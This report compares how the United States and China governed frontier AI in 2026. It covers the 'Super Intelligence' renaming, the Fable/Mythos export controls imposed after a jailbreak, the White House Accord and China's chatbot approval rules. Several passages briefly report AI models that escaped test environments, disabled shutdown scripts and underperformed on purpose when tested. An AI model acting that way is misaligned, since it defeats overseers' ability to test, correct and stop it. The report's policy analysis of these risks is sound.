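Model testing is the part of the plan that matters most for AGI, because a government would need it to know when AI had reached some threshold. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the tests, and the Wilson Center considers it a working operation. But the public record doesn't show how other agencies use CAISI's findings in procurement or in protecting infrastructure. No published part of the plan sets out what officials should do if CAISI finds that a model can do most of what people can do.

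Officials have acted quickly when a particular model worried them. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted non-US persons' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. This response to one product was improvised, eleven months after a plan that did not cover such a situation in any detail. Around the same time, the White House began preparing for more capable AI, though again without naming an endpoint. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told national security agencies to get access to advanced models faster and to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing.

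In its National Policy Framework of March 2026, the administration asked Congress to pass laws on child protection, the local effects of data centres, censorship and workforce training, and to override some state AI rules. The Wilson Center's list of the framework's subjects does not include AGI.

### Renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

Six months after that framework, the White House ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", a term that sounds much more ambitious. Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The order cites no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc,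 2026).

The president signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September. It directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and not to acknowledge the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" where the rule applies. The order applies only as far as the law permits. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (Wiley Rein, 2026) explains that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

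The preamble makes what may be the strongest claim about AI's generality in any of Trump's orders. It says today's frontier systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human ...", and presents their improvement as the start of a new era. But the operative definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), says Super Intelligence means the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. Trump's January 2025 order used the same definition. It is broad enough to include spam filters, because it covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set.

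The science adviser, Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a better definition. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the proposal had to include draft legislation on a federal definition of Super Intelligence, possible changes to statutes that refer to AI, and any further executive action. The deadline was 28 November. Kratsios does not appear to have published a proposal by 6 December, when Giella was still giving the borrowed definition. He may have delivered one privately, since the order sends the draft to the president, according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026) from Inside the Suits, a small website that has tracked the order's progress.

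The new definition could matter much more than the new name. If Kratsios keeps the old wording under the new name, nothing of substance will change. If he proposes a threshold, such as systems that outperform experts across most fields, Congress would have to decide for the first time whether to draw a legal line between ordinary AI and something like AGI. Wiley Rein expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he promoted American technology and opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation. Nothing in the firm's summary of the speech suggests that he has a threshold in mind.

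Agencies have adopted the name "Super Intelligence" unevenly. Inside the Suits recorded that on 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence", but that by 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". In December Giella found that a State Department page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, used both terms, and that six of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI".

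Official vocabulary is now an unreliable guide to American intentions, much as *tongyong rengong zhineng* is to Chinese ones. A count of "super intelligence" in federal documents would show a sharp rise in the autumn of 2026, with no change in the technology they describe. The White House's fact sheet on the order also applies the new term to older policies. It refers to the previous administration's "SI policies" and to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, when officials were still writing "artificial intelligence". A reader in Beijing who missed the definition could easily conclude that Washington had been planning for superintelligence for years.

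Some members of Congress still use "superintelligence" in its older sense, which is narrower than the order's and excludes ordinary AI such as spam filters. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in early December that Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it meant a frontier model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

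### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on 4 October 2026, five days after signing the order. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and government personnel director Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

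The Force's main purpose, in Trump's words, is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Under its charter, which bars overregulation, the Force is to plan for threats from the technology and report after 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027.

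These two instructions can conflict, because the obvious response to some threats is regulation. Under the charter, the government can still prepare for threats by hardening its networks or collecting intelligence on foreign laboratories, neither of which requires regulating an American company. But it would be awkward for the Force to conclude that the main danger came from an American model. On the day of the renaming order, Vance had already said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

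Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump regards AI partly as a security matter, and Clayton can see secret reporting on China that most domestic agencies can't. The other leaders fit a broader remit. A body set up to prepare for AGI would probably give a leading role to the officials at CAISI who test frontier models, but none of the four named leaders runs CAISI. The personnel director is more useful for spreading AI through the civil service than for preparing for AGI.

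Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority or budget. Its members can use the powers of their own agencies, but doing so may complicate the Force's work with companies. For example, Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments.

The Force does not seem to have announced any meetings or interim findings by early December. Giella credits it with guidance on corporate compliance, but links to an announcement from a Justice Department task force with a similar name, which may be a separate body. The 120-day report, which should be more informative, is due within a day or so of the Pentagon's report on its AGI committee. Officials may therefore describe the same technology to two audiences at almost the same time, calling it SI in one report and AGI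 in the other.

### A plan for AGI or for leadership

The White House texts are best read as plans for American leadership in AI generally. A plan for AGI as a distinct event would need a way to recognise AGI and some idea of what to do when it came. The action plan has neither, and the renaming order introduces a grander name without setting a threshold for it. The commission defined AGI but did not say what to do after the country acquired it.

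In an interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump also judged safety measures by their effect on the country's rank. According to Inside the Suits, he said that President Xi was "all in to SI" and that he didn't mind guardrails so long as they did not put the United States "in a deep second position". The same test would apply to both chatbots and AGI. This test also makes American caution depend on what officials believe about China, the subject on which the commission's evidence was weakest.

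The action plan does much to supply land, electricity and permits for AI. If Washington is quietly pursuing AGI, that may be all it has to do, because the companies are building it. But the same policies would also make sense if Washington had a different aim. The plan's provisions for workers are harder to reconcile with an expectation that AGI will arrive soon. By August 2026, the Wilson Center could cite a framework for AI literacy, a website for apprenticeships and about $50 million in retraining grants. The grants come to less than a dollar per American worker, and a government that expected machines to do most economically valuable work within a few years would presumably have budgeted more.

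## How the United States regulates frontier models

No federal statute requires an American company to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Yet three times between April and June 2026, the Trump administration decided who could use one. Each time, officials were reacting to a particular model, usually because of its hacking ability, and they used a different mix of requests and legal powers.

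### Mythos and the first informal controls

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic finished Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave the model only to selected companies and government bodies so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The White House then asked Anthropic not to give more users access. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials worried that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve both more customers and the government.

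Anthropic could in theory have refused, because the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no published threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, the 2025 action plan's main author, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Officials also applied it unevenly. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests, but that officials examined OpenAI's plans to widen access less closely.

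Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). But CAISI's staff do not necessarily have access to classified information or the intelligence agencies' hacking expertise, and those agencies wanted to test the models themselves. The executive order that followed was partly a settlement of this dispute.

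### The draft that Trump refused to sign

The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying in. Under the draft, developers could have voluntarily given the government up to 90 days of access to their most advanced models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support.

Trump told reporters that he didn't like parts of the order. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March, had telephoned him that morning. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) summarise Sacks's reported argument that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, which would slow American companies, and China would then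 take the lead.

There are other explanations for the postponement. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several chief executives could not attend. One of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against the order, but Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, both say the two men spoke to Trump only after he had decided. Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) adds that technology companies had pressed for a 14-day window, which would have benefited them considerably whatever China was doing.

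Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but conceded that the 90 days would put a company that took part at a real disadvantage, since it would ship later than one that did not. They also doubted that CAISI could keep up, because developers had recently released six models in three months. The draft governed releases, so a company could have kept using a new model in its own research during the review. The delay would have mainly affected customers and revenue.

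Trump signed a revised version in private twelve days later. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR (2026), found the two texts substantially the same, except that the window was cut from 90 days to 30. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also calls them nearly identical. Sacks's fear that voluntary review would become compulsory applied equally to the version Trump signed. If concern about China decided the matter in May, its main effect was to shorten the window.

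Republican politics may explain why the order was revived. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had urged him to make testing compulsory. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 79% of Republican voters favoured government tests before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also reportedly wanted the order signed.

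### What the order of 2 June does

Executive Order 14409 applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines only by their advanced cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could do most office work but was mediocre at hacking, though it might cover a specialised hacking system. The strongest general models also tend to be the best at hacking, so the order will probably cover many of the models that matter for AGI.

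The order's text, as the White House published it, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build the following procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
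3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners then get early access, mainly to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period ends when a model is released to trusted partners, though many summaries say it ends at public release. The order sets no interval between the two releases, so the government could see a model well over 30 days before the public does. Press accounts say the 90 days in the May draft ran up to public release. If so, the cut from 90 days to 30 was smaller than it looks. BGR, however, treats both periods as ending when the partners get the model.

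The order gives the NSA the decision that the Commerce Department had wanted to keep. It lists Commerce only as one of the bodies to consult. The draft sent that consultation directly to the head of the institute that houses CAISI, but the final version routes it through the commerce secretary. A classified threshold makes it harder for attackers to learn what the government is testing for. It also means a developer may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

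Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members are to coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. The clearinghouse is meant to help defenders handle the flaws that models like Mythos find. Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month, far more than maintainers can fix at once. CISA soon issued a directive that gives federal civilian agencies 72 hours to patch the most dangerous flaws (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

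To answer Sacks's objection, the drafters included a clause under which nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only that section, so it does not stop an agency from finding a licensing power in another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

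Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told Bessent about it. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

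| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce orders Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model; Anthropic shuts off both for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets about 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
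| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, which is why Americans lost access too.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one this broad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

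The letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce applied this second provision to people of every foreign nationality and did not specify the military-intelligence uses.

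It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let them run a copy. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

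The government's best reply is that rivals can use distillation, which means training their own models on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak, because the same regulations do not treat sharing compiled software with foreigners as a release of technology, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the legal basis was at least plausible. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so it may have avoided defending the theory in court.

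The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks, defending the administration, said it made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but government testers could check these claims.

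Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the results are right, the controls kept nothing from Chinese hackers that they couldn't get from a Chinese model. Officials may not have known this on 12 June. But a department worried mainly about China would have had little reason to cut off Canadians. In the same month, Commerce was also reportedly holding back a trade blacklist that was to include the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

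Some observers suspected that the controls on Anthropic reflected a grudge. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the controls. The treatment of OpenAI weakens this explanation a little. At the end of June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted American organisations. OpenAI agreed, though it had not planned to restrict them, and the wider release followed in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The administration seems to have worried about hacking with either company's models, but to have been harsher with Anthropic, which had said no to the government.

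White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass Anthropic's safeguards. Security experts said this might be impossible, and the officials settled for less. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and a share of its compute for government research. These promises go further than the voluntary framework of 2 June, and Anthropic made them while its main product was off the market.

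*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that a licence is "no longer required". Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors would not have liked the risk of another shutdown. Sacks had warned in May that voluntary review could turn into licensing, but in June he defended a licence requirement that Commerce had imposed on a single company by letter.

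### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day he renamed AI "Super Intelligence", Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that companies training and releasing frontier models should have:

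- controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these and see that the company acts on them

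The accord covers more dangers than the June order. It also says companies should make sure their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently reported this happening during tests. But the outside auditors report to the company's board, and the accord creates no new legal duties or penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the industry should police itself.

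The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Companies could use the accord to build the auditing profession that a later law would need, or cite it as a reason not to pass one.

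Competition with China does not explain well why the accord exists, since the incidents that led to it happened in American laboratories. It better explains why the accord is voluntary. Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" AI, and in November he said that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the country in second place. However, a president who simply disliked regulation would also have chosen a voluntary accord.

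### The NSA and cryptography research

The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies had separately used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had told the government first and were withholding their methods. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause.

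This request concerned research inside the companies, while the government's earlier interventions had all concerned who could use a finished product. If officials can ask a laboratory to stop a line of research because its results are dangerous, they could make the same request about AI that improves AI. Such a request is not binding, however, and two companies can comply with it far more easily than a whole field can. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the work because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

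Fear of foreign intelligence services, including China's, probably explains more here than in the case of Fable. A rival that learned of the weaknesses early could read messages before their owners changed the encryption. The NSA also breaks codes, so it had a second reason to want few people to know the details.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. The draft would turn several voluntary practices into legal requirements for the largest frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators.

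| Measure | Legal force | What the government gains | Penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Voluntary | Up to 30 days with a model before selected partners get it | None |
| Export-control letter | Binding at once | Power to decide which foreigners may use a model | Penalties under export law |
| White House Accord | "Morally binding" | No new powers | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Binding if enacted | Incident reports and compulsory outside audits | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

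In exchange, the draft would place a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Lau and colleagues list frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois among those affected. States could still apply their general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection, and regulate how people use AI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require independent audits. The federal draft would displace this law and be stricter on these points. However, Congress might later weaken the federal duties or extend the ban on state rules. Civil society organisations, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the pre-emption. Before the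 draft appeared, Representative Sam Liccardo had withdrawn his support because he thought its safety standards were too weak to justify overriding the states.

Obernolte and Trahan published the text as a discussion draft, a version released for comment before a formal bill. It had not become law by November, when Amodei was still asking Congress for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill to establish CAISI by law. This would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close the testing centre, although Congress would still have to fund it.

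The draft's pre-emption of state rules looks more like a concession to win Republican and industry support for federal rules than a measure to compete with China. Supporters of pre-emption often say that a patchwork of state rules would help China overtake the United States, and Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws relied on a similar argument about dominance. But the draft also includes audits and daily fines, which that argument alone would not have required.

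### The argument over pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors. They worried that this process could move faster than people could check it. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him.

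Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

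Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually in ways that hurt smaller rivals. The criticism has some merit. A company worth about $1 trillion can easily afford an auditing department, but the expense could put a newcomer out of business. The DeepLearning.AI article makes a similar complaint about government control of releases. But the waiting period would apply to whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Amodei had also proposed in June that governments should be able to block risky releases. He repeated the proposal after the government blocked one of Anthropic's, though he objected that it had not used a fair or transparent process.

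Officials on both sides of the argument over reviewing frontier models fear losing to China, so that fear cannot by itself explain which side they take. Sacks thinks that delay in the United States would give China the lead. Bessent belonged to the faction that wanted the models reviewed, yet he has also said that it would be "game over" if America did not win in AI. How dangerous officials think the models are probably matters more. Bessent has described AI-designed pathogens as the "ultimate threat", while Sacks said in May that reviews before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist".

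The kind of international effort the employees want would answer Sacks's objection only if China joined and other countries could verify its compliance. A waiting period for American companies alone would do little harm if Chinese laboratories were years behind, but the United States could lose its lead if they were only a few months behind. The administration has already accepted delays of several weeks to Fable and GPT-5.6, but those made customers wait for access while the companies' own researchers could mostly keep working. Amodei's waiting period would slow the research itself, and Trump has not yet agreed to any measure that does so.

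## How China regulates AI

Chinese companies, unlike American ones, need government approval before they open a chatbot to the public. But officials designed the approval process mainly to control the content that models produce for users. It does little to limit how capable a model may be or how its developer uses it in private.

### A new chatbot's route to market

China has no general AI law. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *AI Governance in China*, calls the existing rules a patchwork of laws, regulations, policies and standards. For a chatbot, the central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies put into force in August 2023. A company that has trained a language model and wants to offer it as an app goes through roughly these stages:

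1. The company checks its training data. The measures require lawful sources and consent for the use of personal information. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, added numbers in a 2024 technical document: staff must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. It tests the model's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.
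3. It sends this security assessment to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own tests and forwards the application to Beijing.
4. It files its algorithm in a national registry under rules from 2022, and explains what the algorithm is for and how it works. The public sees only part of the filing.
5. It labels what the model produces. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed a mark that people can notice and another in the file's metadata.
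6. After launch, it must block illegal output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat, and report the problem. The CAC can demand details of the training data and suspend the service.

The model also must not refuse more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer, some of which are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

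An app built on a model that has already passed needs only a simpler local registration. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national process and 435 apps had registered locally, according to a ChatGPT answer that Cowhig (2026) reprints in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, so these figures are not very reliable. The process is in regular use. Shanghai announced two newly filed services, including Apple Intelligence, on 15 July 2026 and 16 more on 27 July, according to headlines from the financial news outlet Yicai (2026).

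| Text | Status | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on algorithms (2022), generative AI (2023) and labelling (2025) | Binding | File, pass the assessment, label output |
| TC260's tests of data and answers | Recommended standard, which officials use to judge applications | Meet the pass marks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | Manage a long list of risks, including loss of control |
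| Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | Policy document | Be able to detect and stop improper behaviour |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Instructions to officials | Nothing directly |

### What the process protects

The 2023 measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They ban pornography, false information, and output that incites subversion of state power, separatism or ethnic hatred, or that undermines social stability. TC260's tests cover 31 risks, ranging from banned political content and discrimination to commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. In the 2024 document, TC260 also advised companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

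Chinese regulators can write very specific rules for products that affect families. In 2026 they finalised a regulation on AI companions that bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. They do not appear to have written an equally specific binding rule for models that can break into computer networks.

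### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

Chinese officials address extreme risks mostly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The Geopolitechs article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law.

Its drafters nevertheless took loss of control seriously from the start. In 2024 they wrote that they could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In version 2.0, a year later, they added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and they made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The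 Straits Times, 2026) mentions an expert commentary on the CAC's website that linked this principle to threats to human survival.

Version 2.0 also included the risk that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It paired each risk with technical countermeasures and called for a national system of AI safety assessment. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought good assessments would be critical if China wanted to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation. They added that the science of measuring these risks was immature everywhere.

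TC260 replaced version 2.0 of its framework with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped to draft the new version, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Much of what the framework treats as a risk has already happened. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that agents could decide to attack a network while pursuing a legitimate task. It also says that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of this might exceed human control. A similar worry led employees of American AI companies to publish *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

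However, TC260 uses "safety" broadly (the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security). Its list of risks includes foreign export controls, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. It also calls innovation and development the "first priority", though it describes the prevention of risk as the starting point and purpose of governance.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said in a state television interview that the framework was not compulsory but that regulators could use it as a yardstick for companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). TC260's chatbot tests are also voluntary in form, but companies can hardly ignore them. However, it is much harder for a provincial official to check whether a company has prepared adequately for a model that hides its abilities than to count how many answers a chatbot gets wrong.

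Chinese experts and officials also differ on how urgent the problem is. One major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China* #24. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that the leadership had put AI safety on its agenda but had not made up its mind.

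Two months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, quotes him as also calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 repeated that list almost word for word in version 3.0. That version's greater attention to loss of control may therefore partly reflect officials repeating their leader's language, although the incidents it describes were also real reasons to revise the text.

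### The Cybersecurity Law and the Five-Year Plan

Statutes and plans have more authority than the framework but contain much less about extreme risks. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. It creates no new duties for AI developers, as *AI Safety in China* #23 pointed out.

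Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives the article more weight, saying in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) that it provides a solid legal basis for making AI trustworthy, reliable and controllable. Ministries can cite it when they write rules, but it imposes no requirements on developers until they do.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which includes the short clause on exploring paths to general AI, also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. It calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI points out in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* that this language closely follows what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025, and that the previous plan only briefly mentioned AI safety technology.

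The plan's only examples of dangers are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Officials who must show results can do so by registering more algorithms or catching more deepfakes, and the plan gives them no particular reason to study AI-designed pathogens. However, a planner could reasonably leave out details that might be outdated within five years.

Emergency planning could eventually cover such dangers. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, used the March 2026 legislative session to propose an emergency system for AI incidents, with regular drills involving several departments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) examines how frontier safety policies could help with such planning. In these policies, developers state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them.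 The EU's code of practice and recent American state laws already rely on such policies.

### Ethics reviews, standards and the missing AI law

Some of the measures that China introduced or expanded in 2026 apply before a product goes on sale. Under general research-ethics rules from 2023, outside experts must re-examine certain projects after an institution's own ethics committee has approved them. The list of such projects includes highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger safety or health. Regulators added AI-specific ethics rules in 2026, and by August the industry ministry was organising several cities to carry out reviews, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The 2023 list clearly covers a system that controls hospital equipment, but it fits a general model with no particular use yet less well, even if that model is far more capable.

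The ministry also said that China had written nearly 200 key AI standards. A standards body published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a safety test for large models to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

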